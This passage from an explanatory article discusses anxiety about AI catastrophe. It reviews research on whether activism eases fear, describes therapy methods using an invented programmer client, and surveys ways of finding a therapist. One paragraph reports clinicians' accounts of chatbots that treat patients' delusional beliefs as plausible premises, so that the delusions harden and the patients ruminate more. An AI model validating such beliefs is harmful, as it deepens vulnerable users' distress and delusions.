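No study seems to have measured AI campaigners' distress before and after they started campaigning. The nearest research concerns eco-anxiety, or anxiety about climate change and environmental loss. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) pooled 20 studies and found that more anxious people tended to do more for the environment. The average correlation was 0.24, so anxiety accounted for less than 6 per cent of the variation in behaviour. The correlation was stronger for public and collective action such as protest (0.36) than for private acts such as saving energy (0.22), and stronger in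 adults (0.30) than in adolescents (0.18). Results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.22, with anxious people doing less, to 0.61.

Action could relieve anxiety even though the people who act are more anxious. If people who rate their fear at 8 out of 10 join a campaign that lowers it to 6, while people at 3 stay at home, a survey will find that the campaigners are more anxious, even though campaigning helped them. Campaigning could also look helpful when it isn't. If people at 8 are too frightened to take part and people at 4 join, the campaigners will look calmer even if campaigning has no effect. Spare time, money or supportive friends could also make people both calmer and more active. Of the 60 results in the meta-analysis, 53 came from studies that measured people only once, which can't distinguish between these possibilities.

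Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues (2022), in *Climate change anxiety and mental health*, asked whether action weakens the link between climate anxiety and other symptoms. They surveyed 284 American students in late 2020. Among students who had done little collective action, each extra point on a five-point measure of climate-related rumination and distress was associated with 3.3 more points on a 24-point depression questionnaire. Among the most active students, the difference was 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance.

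Later papers cite this result as evidence that collective action protects people, but it is fragile. The researchers ran eight such tests, covering two measures of climate anxiety, two kinds of action and two sets of symptoms. Only this one reached statistical significance, with a p-value of 0.037. If action made no difference and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be:

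1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Collective action didn't significantly weaken the link between climate anxiety and symptoms of general anxiety, although the volunteer's slogan leads people to expect that it would.

Schwartz and colleagues also analysed written answers from 37 of the most distressed students, who described feeling helpless and gave fewer details of collective action. One wanted to join a climate group but found it very hard to meet people during the pandemic. Inaction may have made these students feel worse, or despair may have stopped them from acting.

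Other surveys differ on which kind of action goes with feeling better. A Canadian study, *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, found less distress among people who took individual action and more among those who took collective action, as an earlier study had after severe bushfires. But *Protecting nature in diverse ways* found that people who engaged in advocacy were more satisfied with life, though it leaves open which one causes the other.

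The evidence on agency is also unclear. In *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, the more engaged activists were more confident that they could make a difference, but they also worried more and had poorer mental health. *Scoping review*, which covers climate anxiety in children and young people, found three studies that linked hope or a sense of agency to more anxiety, and two that linked pessimism or low confidence to more anxiety. A sense of agency may therefore be valuable without being calming, since people who believe their efforts matter also have more reason to worry about whether they are doing enough.

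### Following activists for a year

Repeated surveys of the same people are more informative. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people’s collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 people aged 16 to 35 in the United Kingdom, then tried to survey them again after six and twelve months. At the start, 151 were environmental activists or volunteers and 90 were not. The table shows the difference between the two groups at each later survey, adjusted for starting scores.

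| Activists and volunteers compared with others | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 5.6 points higher | 2.2 points higher |
| General anxiety and depression | 3.7 points lower | No clear difference |
| Connection to other people | 6.4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Distress about climate change | 5.4 points higher | No clear difference |
| Disruption of daily life by climate worries | No clear difference | 5.5 points lower |

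The activists and volunteers therefore did better in general but felt worse about climate change, at least for the first six months. After a year, thoughts about the climate interfered less with their sleep, work and relationships. If a frightened person joins a campaign and feels worse about AI after a few months, it may still help her later, but she can't count on the improvement these people had.

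Thompson and colleagues also tested whether a greater sense of connection to other people, or greater hope, explained these benefits. Connection accounted for about 13 per cent of the difference in well-being, but neither explained why climate worries eased. After adjustment for other differences between participants, those who had gained more of either by six months tended to have more climate distress at twelve months. These results support the idea that company improves well-being, but not that it eases the fear itself.

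The study has serious limitations. The activists and volunteers were already involved at the first survey, so the researchers didn't observe anyone starting. Only 127 people completed the last survey. The researchers adjusted for the characteristics of those who dropped out, but that can't fully correct for people who stopped answering because they burnt out during the study. The six-month survey also took place in a hot summer when some British activists faced long prison sentences, which may explain part of the rise in distress.

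Randomly assigning people to act avoids the problem that those who choose to act may differ from those who don't. *Proenvironmental Behavior Increases Subjective Well-Being* included a randomised experiment with 545 American undergraduates, in which students who added environmentally friendly acts to their daily routine felt happier and found more meaning in life. This is good evidence that small useful acts can improve well-being. But activities chosen purely to make people feel good worked about as well, and people who feel happier and find more meaning may still be afraid. Encouragement alone doesn't seem to be enough. In a randomised trial, *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, a short positive video did not reduce climate anxiety.

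An AI campaign with more volunteers than it can train could run a better test by randomly assigning them to start now or in three months, and measuring everyone's fear, sleep and well-being in the meantime. It could also offer a third group a weekly social evening, to test whether any benefit comes from campaigning itself or from spending time with other people.

### Burnout and guilt

People who had bad experiences with activism are less likely to recommend it, and less likely to still be involved when someone asks. Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, avoided this problem by interviewing 17 former climate activists in California as well as 18 current ones. Twenty of the 35 gave reduced climate anxiety as one reason they had stayed involved, and former activists mentioned it nearly as often as current ones. This is some of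 the best support for the volunteer's claim, although it relies on people's memories of what kept them going.

Twenty-three of the same 35 people named burnout or overwork as an obstacle. Burnout alone doesn't explain who left, since current activists mentioned it more often (14 of 18, against 9 of 17). Former activists were more likely to have disagreed with their group's strategy or to have missed a sense of community. They were also more likely to say that climate anxiety had motivated them (12 of 17, against 6 of 18). With so few people, this difference could be chance, but it is a reason for caution about joining a campaign mainly to get rid of fear.

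*Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* (Lord, Reilly and Löffler-Stastka, 2025) cites an estimate that 50 to 60 per cent of activists burn out. The researchers interviewed five activists who had needed to stop or cut back. One, Hazel, had been optimistic before joining and had avoided thinking about the worst of the crisis, but could no longer do so once the crisis was part of daily life. Several felt that too few people shared the burden. Sunny reasoned that the workload would never fall if the group stayed at 20 people. Because the researchers chose people who had burnt out, the interviews help explain how burnout happens but can't establish how common it is. AI campaigners who expect catastrophe within a few years probably face similar pressure.

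Greenberg describes a cycle in which frightened people push themselves very hard, burn out, rest and start again. He told Rodriguez that people often do get work done out of guilt, which is why they are afraid to give it up. He suggests trying other motives, such as working with a friend or promising oneself a reward, on small, low-stakes tasks. A therapist on an earlier 80,000 Hours episode admitted to struggling with the belief that leaving any energy unused is morally wrong, but answered that people who use up energy as soon as they recover it always have almost none left.

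Some people can't begin activism at all. *How to deal with burnout on a burning planet* (Davenport, 2026), a climate therapist's advice column, includes a letter from a 31-year-old who had twice driven to a canvassing event and left without getting out of the car. The letter-writer had come to believe that nothing they did could make a real difference to the climate crisis, and couldn't tell whether they were seeing clearly or were just afraid. Telling such a person that action cures anxiety may only give them another reason to feel they have failed. They may need a much easier first task, as the PauseAI volunteer did, or treatment before any task.

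### When a career change goes wrong

A career change can be much harder on a person than a few tiring evenings. Below the earlier 80,000 Hours episode, someone posted an anonymous response to a survey about an effective altruism group in Washington. The respondent had loved their job working with children. After joining a reading group and a fellowship in 2020, they became convinced that the movement needed them and left their "low impact" career.

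For years afterwards they were neither happy nor productive. They stayed partly because many people around them were also suffering and still working. When they finally tried to go back, they could no longer do their old job as well, and the family support they had counted on wasn't available. They put the value of their involvement at minus $100,000, and would give about a third of their net worth to undo it.

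They thought it would have helped if people had encouraged them to keep their existing volunteering, try a project without dropping anything else, and hear the case against a career built around doing the most good. Rodriguez replied that the account was heartbreaking and that she had also found the pressure to have an impact dispiriting.

This is one person's story, so it doesn't show how often such things happen. Moral argument, not fear of AI, seems to have driven the decision. Someone who resigns to escape dread takes the same risks. AI safety organisations turn away most applicants, so that person may not get the work that was supposed to bring relief, and could end up with no salary, repeated rejections and more time to brood.

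### A monthly call or a resignation

Suppose a nurse is frightened of AI and wants to do something about it. She could call her legislator's office on the first Monday of each month, which would take about six hours a year with preparation. Or she could leave nursing to look for a job in AI policy.

| | Monthly call | Leaving her job |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Probably small, with some sense of agency but little company | Could be large, or she could feel worse, because she would face the subject every day |
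| Cost | About six hours a year | Her salary, seniority and colleagues, and perhaps months of applications |
| If it doesn't help | She stops calling | She may not get her old post back |

No study has compared the two, so the entries on relief are guesses. She can't know in advance whether working on AI will steady her or keep her awake, so it makes sense to start with the call, which lets her find out with little commitment. If it goes well, she could make her calls with a local group for company, then take an evening course or ask for unpaid leave to try a short project. At each stage, she should check after a month or two whether she is sleeping better or worse.

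Fixing the date also matters, because ringing whenever she felt afraid could become a form of reassurance seeking. A call on the first Monday doesn't depend on her mood, and once she has made it, she has kept her promise and can take the rest of the month off without guilt.

Small steps don't suit everyone. A graduate with savings and no dependants can change direction fairly easily, and an engineer who believes her own work is making catastrophe more likely has a reason to leave whether or not leaving calms her. But for most people, it is sensible to ask before resigning whether they would still want the new job if they knew it would leave them just as frightened.

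### Acting without expecting relief

Many activists would object to treating activism as a way to cope, because they act to reduce the danger and not to feel better. Eighteen of the 35 people whom Castiglione and colleagues interviewed stayed involved partly because they thought acting was right whether or not it succeeded. Thompson and colleagues note that young activists don't act primarily for their own benefit. These researchers also question whether people should aim to suppress climate distress, since nobody can respond to a painful reality without engaging with it.

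If action is justified by its effects on the world, people should choose what to do by those effects. A cheerful march with friends may be more soothing than a dull evening commenting on a draft law, but the comments may do more good. How calm a person feels afterwards is poor evidence of how much she has achieved. The arguments above about long odds also apply to the choice between actions.

This view also means that someone who campaigns for a year and is still afraid hasn't done it wrong. Someone who has little to contribute and feels worse after every meeting doesn't have to keep looking for a form of activism that will cure her. A campaigner who still lies awake after making his calls needs help with the fear itself, which more calls are unlikely to provide.

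## How therapists treat fear of a threat that may be real

Much treatment for anxiety works by showing people that they have overestimated a danger. Someone who thinks a racing heart means a heart attack can run up the stairs, feel his heart race, and see that no heart attack follows. A therapist can't set up a similar test for someone who thinks AI may kill everyone by 2040, and can't honestly promise him that it won't.

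Advice for the public mostly passes over this difficulty. *Survey* (2026), from the therapy company Thriveworks, reports that one in four Americans feels anxious about AI, and suggests keeping a journal and challenging negative thoughts. GoodTherapy's *AI Anxiety* teaches readers to notice the belief that AI will destroy their career, then ask whether it is realistic and what the evidence is. Those questions are sensible for a career worry, because the reader can look at job adverts or talk to her manager. Asking them about extinction leads into the argument over p(doom), which a therapy session will not settle.

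A reader of Grist, an environmental magazine, wrote to Leslie, a climate therapist who answers letters there. Therapy had taught the reader to recognise catastrophic thinking and work out what was more realistic, but the reader asked, what if reality itself is becoming more catastrophic? Leslie answered that the goal has to change, so that clients ask what they can do given what they already understand, rather than how bad things are. She calls this "functional clarity".

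### A programmer who checks the news forty times a day

The client in this example is invented and combines problems that therapists describe. He is 34, writes software for a chain of pharmacies and, after reading a lot about AI risk, puts p(doom) at 30 per cent. He checks AI news forty times a day, which takes two hours in total. He has given up Tuesday football and sleeps badly, and when he plays with his daughter he feels he ought to be doing something about AI instead.

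His therapist would start by asking what exactly frightens him. Blashki finds that his patients' anxiety usually eases once their concerns become specific and actionable, and says that "AI" is too broad a concern to be useful. The programmer might realise that half his checking is about layoffs, which he can prepare for, and half is about extinction, which is specific but gives him little to act on. The therapist should also ask what else was going on when the checking began. In 80,000 Hours' *Hannah Boettcher on the mental health challenges*, Boettcher, a therapist, says that many of her clients take existential risk very seriously, but that it is seldom the main reason they come to her.

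The programmer also predicts that he will miss something vital if he stops checking, be unable to cope if he lets himself feel the fear, and be unable to enjoy football while the threat remains. Although he can't test his forecast about AI, he can test these predictions within a fortnight.

### How much fear to keep

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours about a question he learned from David Burns, who helped popularise CBT: if a magic dial controlled how much fear you feel, where would you set it? Burns came up with the dial because some patients thought their therapists wanted to eliminate their fear, and resisted because that didn't seem right to them. Rodriguez had been drawn to the idea that constant fear was proportionate to the danger, but when Greenberg asked her about the dial, she immediately said she would turn it way down, though not to zero. Mary Alvord, a psychologist quoted in Scientific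 American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*, likewise says that some anxiety motivates people but too much paralyses them.

Suppose the programmer rates his fear at 80 out of 100 and would prefer it to be 20. He and his therapist can then share the goal of lowering it, even if they disagree about AI. If he says he would leave it at 80, she can ask what he gained last week from being at 80 instead of 20.

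A setting of 20 can mean fear that comes and goes, rather than slight fear all day. Greenberg points out that even grief comes in waves. A few days after a death, a person may eat breakfast without thinking about it and be overwhelmed that afternoon. Similarly, the programmer might be badly frightened for half an hour on Sunday and feel no fear at football. The dial only helps him choose a goal, which he still has to reach.

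Greenberg also argues against constant vigilance. High alert prepares people for drastic action, but staying on alert harms the mind and body, including digestion. Olympic athletes rest because they want to win, and a soldier who goes into battle terrified makes his side more likely to lose. Greenberg's grandfather had good reason to fear that the Nazis would take over the world, and he went and fought them. The case against vigilance is stronger for the programmer because, unlike the people in these examples, he has no drastic action to prepare for.

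### Changing what he does all day

Since disputing the 30 per cent wouldn't help, a CBT therapist can work on the programmer's habits, starting with the news. He deletes the apps, picks one weekly newsletter and reads it on Fridays. Greenberg himself subscribes to a service that sends one news story a day, and often finds even that one not worth reading. If Greenberg's 97 per cent guess is right, the programmer's 280 checks a week turn up eight or nine surprises at most, and he probably wouldn't need to act on any of them before Friday. Someone who works in AI policy needs more news than this, and Greenberg recommends that they choose a few good sources and a routine they trust, so that they can stop watching the rest of the time.

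People often scroll because they are tired, but alarming posts are not restful. Greenberg suggests replacing the scrolling with something that meets the same need and that they will be glad to have done. The programmer could walk the dog or call a friend. An online course in machine learning would be a poor substitute because it is more work.

The next step is worry time, twenty minutes that the programmer puts in his calendar at six each evening. If there is something he can do about AI, he does it then or schedules it. If there isn't, he can talk to someone or be kind to himself about how hard it is. When the worry turns up at other times, he tells himself that he hasn't forgotten it and will think about it at six. Boettcher imagines doing this at a concert, where nothing she could do about AI during the song would help. She calls it a healthy version of suppressing thoughts. It may work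 better than trying not to think about AI, because he will come back to the worry.

He also goes back to things he has dropped. Therapists call this behavioural activation and use it mainly for depression, in which people withdraw, feel worse and withdraw further. The client predicts how much he will enjoy an activity, does it anyway and rates it afterwards. His first week might look like this:

| Activity | Enjoyment he predicted (0–10) | Enjoyment he reported |
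|---|---|---|
| Football on Tuesday | 2 | 6 |
| Dinner with his sister | 4 | 7 |
| Repairing his bicycle | 3 | 3 |

Greenberg says people usually enjoy these things more than they expected. The football score is also evidence against the programmer's belief that he couldn't enjoy anything until the danger passed.

The plan is failing if he has only moved the checking, for example by reading forecasts during his worry time or asking a colleague every lunchtime whether anything has happened. It is also failing if he cuts his checks from forty to five but, a month later, still can't sleep and hasn't been back to football, because what he does with the two hours matters more than the number of checks.

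### Making room for the fear

Therapists using traditional cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) dispute irrational thoughts, while those using acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) help clients change how they respond to a thought without disputing it. Boettcher describes a skill called defusion, in which a person steps back from a thought and sees it as a habit of mind that may or may not be true, wise or worth following.

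At eleven at night the programmer thinks, "We have five years left." He rephrases it as "I'm having the thought that we have five years left." He notices the tightness in his chest and the urge to reach for his phone, and doesn't try to get rid of either. Then he asks himself what matters to him right now. He wants to be awake enough to take his daughter swimming in the morning, so he goes to bed, still frightened. During the week he first practises the method on something easier. Boettcher uses it herself when she has to answer an email she dreads. Each day he also does one thing because he values it, whatever his mood.

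The reasoning is that people treat an unpleasant feeling as the danger itself, so they try to get rid of the feeling and neglect what they care about. If the programmer can choose how to spend his evening even while he is afraid, he doesn't have to pretend the thought is false. Boettcher also recommends asking whether the feeling contains anything useful, which it sometimes does.

Acceptance here is like that of Greenberg's gravely ill patient, who accepts the odds and still tries to beat them. A patient in denial is worse off because he may skip treatment, sure that things will work out, and he has to keep fighting off a recurring thought.

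Greenberg describes acceptance as moving one's expectations to fit reality. Someone with $10,000 who loses $3,000 to a scam is miserable about the $7,000 left, but someone with $4,000 who receives $3,000 is delighted with the same balance. The programmer grew up expecting a long and fairly predictable future, and he will feel robbed every day if he measures his life against it. Unlike a bank balance, though, his future is uncertain. He puts the risk at 30 per cent, so he thinks his daughter will probably grow old. He needs to get used to the possibility that she won't, without living as though it were certain, because he doesn't believe it is.

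Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) can go wrong without the client noticing. If he labels his thoughts to make them stop, and is upset when they return, he is still fighting them. He may also talk well about his values without acting on them, for example by saying that football matters to him but never playing. And if he stops opening his bills because he thinks nothing matters now, he has moved from acceptance to resignation.

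### Practising loss and uncertainty

Exposure therapy began as a treatment for phobias and other anxiety disorders. A person who fears spiders looks at pictures of them, then at a spider in a cage, then touches it and finally lets it crawl on her. She learns that spiders are tolerable, and this new learning holds back the old fear. The programmer can't learn in this way that AI is safe, but he might learn that he can bear the fear, that it fades by itself, and that he can leave a question open.

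In one exercise, a client imagines the loss he fears by writing a page, in the present tense, about the evening he hears that nobody can stop what is coming, while his daughter asks what is for breakfast. He reads it aloud on four evenings that week and stays with whatever he feels, without looking up how likely the event is. To practice tolerating uncertainty, when he sees a headline about an AI company pausing its research, he waits until Friday to read the article. He first writes down what he expects to happen while he waits, perhaps that he won't be able to work, and afterwards checks whether he was right.

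The programmer's forty checks a day may not work as exposure, because he escapes each time into the next article or a soothing comment, much as Greenberg's nervous friend relies on the weather report before a flight. Greenberg says people do believe that tracking frightening news will toughen them. Boettcher warns that small escapes can undermine exposure: someone who walks through the spider house at the zoo with half-closed eyes, ready to run, may come out as afraid as before. Rodriguez recognised the habit in herself. She had spent about five hours perfecting a document that a colleague probably expected to take twenty minutes. At other times she shared quick work with a string of apologies, or sent it and then distracted herself for an hour. The programmer might do something similar by muttering "but probably not" after every paragraph he reads aloud.

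Therapists used to judge exposure by whether the client's distress fell from one session to the next. Boettcher says distress often falls, but therapists now usually aim for willingness, the ability to stay in contact with something uncomfortable and still choose freely. By that standard, the programmer is improving if he stays at the table when a colleague mentions AI at lunch, even with his heart pounding. If he dreads the exercise more each week and does less between sessions, it isn't working. Going over the story can also turn into brooding.

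Research on climate anxiety gives some support for working on uncertainty and news together. *Climate anxiety among nursing students* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of 5,096 students and found that intolerance of uncertainty and media exposure were among the factors linked to climate anxiety. Eleven of the studies were cross-sectional, so the link with media exposure may arise because anxious students follow more news. Boettcher's examples of exposure are phobias and perfectionism, so using it for fear of human extinction stretches the method to an event that could really happen. She advises against exposure for its own sake. Nobody who is suicidal or newly bereaved should try the written exercise alone.

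### Death and meaning

Existential therapists treat death and the search for meaning as problems everybody has. On this view, some of the programmer's fear of AI may be fear he would have had to face anyway. Greenberg's research on the general population found that some people think about death five times a day and others go more than a year without thinking about it.

Greenberg and Rodriguez discussed two old arguments against fearing death. One is that nobody minded not existing before they were born, and the other is that death can't harm people while they are alive or once they are gone. Rodriguez replied that she fears loss, and that she had nothing to lose before she was born. The arguments help the programmer even less, because he is thinking about his daughter and about everything people might have gone on to do. Greenberg agrees that extinction would be a tremendous loss and doesn't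 want anyone to pretend otherwise. He thinks some people draw strength from the idea of courage, and others do better with acceptance.

A therapist might ask the programmer to separate three fears: his own death, his daughter's, and the end of everyone. He might then list what he would regret not doing if he had five years left to live, and do one of those things by the weekend, such as visiting his father. Boettcher thinks dread points to something that matters. She thinks about death more than anyone else she knows, and believes she should think about it even more because it makes her feel urgency about what is worth doing.

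Someone who feels hopeless may not need to answer the big questions first. Greenberg compares depression to being trapped in a cave with enough food and water but nothing worth doing. He says the evidence on behavioural activation shows that people can get out by just starting to do things, although thoughtful people assume they must reason their way out. If the programmer has given up nearly everything he enjoyed, he should go back to football before he tries to settle the philosophical questions.

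Existential therapy is also easy to do badly with clever clients. Boettcher warns that people can discuss an anxiety at a high intellectual level to avoid feeling it, and that understanding a problem is "approximately none" of the work. The programmer could enjoy a year of sessions debating whether extinction harms people who will never be born, and still sleep as badly as before.

### Guilt about not doing enough

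The programmer's guilt needs separate attention, since he could become less afraid and still feel that every evening off is a betrayal. Compassion-focused therapists teach people to respond to their own failings as they would to a friend's. Rodriguez long avoided the approach because it sounded like lowering her standards. Boettcher answers that a person can set whatever standard she likes and still treat herself well while working toward it. Constant self-criticism adds more suffering, and she says it also helps performance less than self-compassion does.

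For a week, the programmer writes down each self-accusation and the rule behind it. "You watched a film tonight" rests on the rule that anyone who knows about AI risk must spend every free hour on it. Greenberg likens guilt to a smoke detector, whose alarm is a reason to check for a fire. The programmer therefore checks whether he has really broken a moral rule and whether he would hold his sister to it. He then writes the reply he would send her if she accused herself of the same thing. On Sunday he decides what he will do about AI that month, perhaps make a donation, and treats the matter as closed until the next month.

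Some therapists have clients name the inner voice that accuses them, for example "the Critic", and ask it what it wants. Rodriguez found this useful when part of her wanted to work 80-hour weeks and another part wanted to be a mother. She listened to the part that kept calling her a bad person, thanked it for wanting her to be good, and chose motherhood anyway. Greenberg also finds the technique useful but warns against believing that people literally contain separate parts.

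This work is failing if the programmer is kind to himself only after he has earned it, or if he drops the donation too. Guilt can also be warranted. If his employer moved from pharmacies to building AI systems he considers dangerous, he would have a real decision to make about his job, and a therapist shouldn't soothe the guilt away.

### Dismissing the fear or endorsing the belief

A therapist would probably mix these methods, and the choice between them may matter less than it seems. Boettcher told 80,000 Hours that the type of therapy doesn't strongly predict results. It matters more that clients trust the therapist, feel understood and believe the therapist is on their side. A therapist can lose that trust by treating a reasonable fear as a symptom, but she shouldn't try to keep it by agreeing with a belief that nobody has examined.

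Whestler, a forum member who was having a particularly bad time, went to two sessions and got only blank looks when trying to explain AI doom. But the therapist was generally unresponsive, and many whom Whestler would have preferred had no free appointments, so this may just have been poor therapy. A commenter claimed that therapists' standard treatment for climate doom is to persuade people to stop worrying, but offered no evidence. Leslie's column is better evidence, because she says she used to look for distorted thinking herself before she understood more of the climate science. Clients whose therapists respond this way may quit, or may spend the session arguing for doom, which rehearses their fear.

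Leslie's present view risks the opposite mistake, which is to endorse a client's mistaken beliefs about a real danger. She writes that the anxiety of climate-aware clients "isn't distorted at all". Yet in the same column she says that people register threats three to five times more intensely than good news, and that doomscrolling makes this worse. The risk is probably greater with AI, because informed people disagree so widely about the odds.

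Therapists may be frightened too. Coleman quotes Candice Thompson, the Silicon Valley therapist, as saying she has "never seen an existential threat like this" in her clinical lifetime. Nothing suggests that she accepts her clients' forecasts uncritically. But a client who heard this from a therapist might take it as expert confirmation, even if the therapist knew less about AI than the client did.

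Nobody seems to have documented a therapist reinforcing a client's belief in AI doom. The closest warning comes from clinicians writing in The New York Times, who describe patients whose delusions grew more rigid after hours of conversation with chatbots that often treated the belief as a plausible premise to explore. More often, they say, these conversations lead to rumination and reassurance seeking that people don't notice in themselves. A sympathetic human listener could encourage rumination in the same way, though the comparison is loose because expecting a catastrophe from AI is not a delusion.

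### Working without settling the odds

A therapist can avoid both mistakes by asking which of the client's decisions depend on how likely catastrophe is. Many of the programmer's decisions don't depend on that likelihood.

| Decision | If the risk is 1% | If it is 30% | If it is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the news forty times a day | No | No | No |
| Play football on Tuesdays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
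| Pay into a pension | Yes | Yes | Depends on the date |
| Leave his job to work on AI safety | Probably not | Perhaps, if he would be good at it | Perhaps, if he would be good at it |

The therapist can help her client with the news and the football without having an opinion about AI. He needs information about the pension and the job that she probably doesn't have. She can still help him decide whom to ask and when to stop asking, and tell him if his research has turned back into checking.

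A therapist might tell her client, "I don't know how likely this is, and I can see why an informed person would be afraid. I can also see that you haven't slept properly since March." If he asks what she thinks the odds are, she can tell him, as long as she makes clear that it's a layperson's guess. Refusing to answer might seem evasive, and he would probably guess her view anyway.

A therapist can leave the odds open without accepting whatever her client says. If he got his 30 per cent estimate from one video, she can tell him he needs to read more without telling him what he will conclude.

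The dial also helps with the concern that a client who learns to live with the danger will stop trying to prevent it. He chose how much fear to keep, and he can turn it up again if he finds himself ignoring things he meant to do. For now, he mostly responds to his fear by reading headlines.

After two months he may be reading his newsletter on Fridays, sleeping and playing football, but still have a bad half-hour on Sundays when he thinks about his daughter's future. He may not need more treatment. In Feeling Good's *#469 Ask David* (2025), Burns answers a journalist's question about the fear of losing a job to AI. He writes that every negative emotion has a healthy and an unhealthy version, and that healthy fear of a realistic danger is not an emotional problem that needs treating.

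## Finding a therapist: specialists, mainstream services and climate-aware networks

Anyone who wants treatment like the programmer's has to find a therapist who has available appointments, charges an affordable fee and is licensed where the client lives. Some people also want a therapist who already knows about AI risk, which can rule out nearly everyone who meets the other three conditions.

### Lists from the AI safety community

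The effective altruism (EA) community has run a service for finding therapists, the EA Mental Health Navigator, since 2019. The community set it up after the 2018 EA Mental Health Survey, in which 191 people said they needed mental health care and 48 per cent of them weren't getting the care they needed. At first, a volunteer searched for therapists on clients' behalf. In an example from *Mental Health Navigator Updates*, a client asks for a therapist in a particular region who offers CBT for under $100 a session, and the volunteer sends back a list of options.

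Mental Health Navigator (2025) explains that this personal service closed for good in early 2024. Most of the volunteers had moved on to new jobs, and the charity couldn't afford the £400 to £500 it cost to recruit and train each replacement. People now search the listings themselves on a separate site for the EA community, which has one table of mental health providers and another of coaches. A coach counted 80 providers in the listings in 2026, though that number may include coaches. According to an earlier Navigator post, only a handful accepted insurance, and most were in the United States or the United Kingdom.

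The rationalist community has the Psychiat-List, which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander launched on his blog, now called Astral Codex Ten, after readers kept asking him to recommend someone. He explained in a post read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) that recommending his own practice would have been a conflict of interest, and that he knew few clinicians outside it. So he took over another member's list of professionals whom rationalists had liked, and asked readers for more names. At first the list was short and mostly covered the San Francisco Bay Area. According to a later guide, *Resources On Mental Health And Finding A Therapist*, the list's prices seem out of date.

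A therapist on these lists may know the community well but know little about AI. They may have helped many clients who feel guilty about how much they donate without ever having met one who expects to die before 2040.

On 7 December 2026, the clinician Ramaiz announced the Frontier Therapist Network, a new project meant for people who work on AI, in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers* (2026). Ramaiz plans to teach two free online classes for licensed clinicians on 2 and 9 January 2027, then publish a directory of those who complete them. If all goes well, a new group will start every month. Clinicians anywhere can take part, but Ramaiz most wants therapists in California, New York and London, and has asked people to nominate those they would recommend.

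Nobody can use the directory yet, and Ramaiz didn't say in the announcement what the classes will cover. Two classes should be enough to explain what p(doom) means and why friends fall out over jobs at AI companies. They won't make a clinician an expert on insomnia or depression, so a client would still need to ask about experience with those conditions.

### Ordinary doctors and therapists

Most frightened people will see a family doctor or a therapist with no connection to the AI safety community. Many of these professionals already have clients who worry about AI, though often not about extinction. Scientific American reports that Mary Alvord's clients mention online privacy, job losses, student cheating and the possibility that people will become obsolete. Elaine Ryan, a psychologist in Ireland, told Business Insider that she keeps hearing "Where do I fit now?" She thinks AI stirs up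 old fears of not being good enough.

Press accounts tend to combine these worries. Coleman's article, which quotes the Silicon Valley therapist Candice Thompson, also quotes Mark Wilkes, a therapist who calls the problem "techistential dread", meaning the dizzying uncertainty about whether a new technology will help or hurt. That could describe almost anyone's feelings about AI. The word "existential" adds to the confusion because, to a therapist, an existential crisis usually concerns death, identity or meaning, and a client can have one without believing that humanity is in danger.

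Suppose a translator and a teacher each tell a doctor that worry about AI is keeping them awake. The translator's agency has halved her rates, so she could use careers advice, a budget, and perhaps some help with losing a craft she loves. The teacher thinks everyone will be dead before his pupils finish university, and careers advice wouldn't help with that fear.

Blashki's advice suits the translator better. He tells patients to learn how AI is used in their own field, including where it fails, and to ask who is responsible when it makes a mistake at work. Learning to spot errors in a chatbot's lesson plan won't make the teacher less afraid of extinction. He could still follow Blashki's advice to avoid sensational coverage and rely on a few trusted sources. Blashki also encourages people to support regulation for transparency, safety and fairness, but the teacher would want to know whether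 a law could stop a dangerous system.

The teacher should begin by telling the clinician which fear he has, because the clinician may otherwise assume it is about work. *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* (2025) proposes a clinical term for the distress of people who have lost, or might lose, their jobs to AI. The symptoms include anxiety, insomnia, depression and confusion about identity, and the teacher could have all of them for a reason other than job loss.

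Seeing a doctor about AI anxiety doesn't necessarily lead to a diagnosis. When a patient told Blashki, half-smiling, about having AI anxiety, Blashki saw persistent unease, not a clinical disorder. A doctor can also check for other causes of poor sleep and refer the patient to a therapist.

Professional advice for therapists about AI often covers how they and their clients use it, rather than distress about its risks. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* helps clinicians talk to patients who turn to chatbots for emotional support. A paper in JAMA Psychiatry, covered in Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), urges therapists to ask about AI use as they ask about sleep, exercise and alcohol. Among courses for clinicians, Palo Alto University's *Therapy in the AI Era* covers software that assists with treatment or paperwork, and Wake Forest University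 advertises a free course on clients' use of chatbots and on using AI as a clinical aid. A therapist who mentions training in AI may therefore know nothing about the arguments for expecting an AI catastrophe.

A therapist's question about AI use could still reveal a client's fear of AI. For example, a client who asks a chatbot every night whether humanity will survive would have to mention it to answer honestly. The therapist could also ask, "Does anything about AI frighten you?"

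### Climate-aware therapists

Climate-aware therapists treat distress about climate change as a response to a real threat. The Climate Psychology Alliance, which has organisations in the United Kingdom and North America, can help people find one. These therapists have practice helping people live with a fear that nobody can promise is false, which someone distressed by AI risk may also need. They may not accept clients whose fear is about AI, or know anything about AI risk, so it helps to ask before booking.

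A climate-aware therapist may be used to treating the danger as established, as Leslie does in her column for Grist. That assumption may not suit a client distressed by AI risk, because the therapist may not think to ask where his p(doom) came from.

The second assumption is that treatment should include action. Konkolý Thege (2026) reviews the ethics codes and position papers of several psychology organisations and argues that psychologists in every kind of job should support efforts to limit climate change, especially collective ones. This argument is about psychologists' own duties rather than what they should prescribe, but a therapist who accepts it may be quick to recommend campaigning. Research on activists is mixed on whether campaigning makes people less afraid.

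Advice about climate distress can also miss what frightens someone about AI. In *Worried About AI?*, Okamoto compares the two and suggests that people anxious about AI may take comfort from governments' efforts to regulate it. When she wrote, the European Union had just approved a draft of its AI Act, which is now law. The act might reassure someone who fears an unfair hiring algorithm, but it might not reassure the teacher, who doubts that anyone could enforce a law against a system cleverer than its inspectors.

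### Does the therapist need to know about AI?

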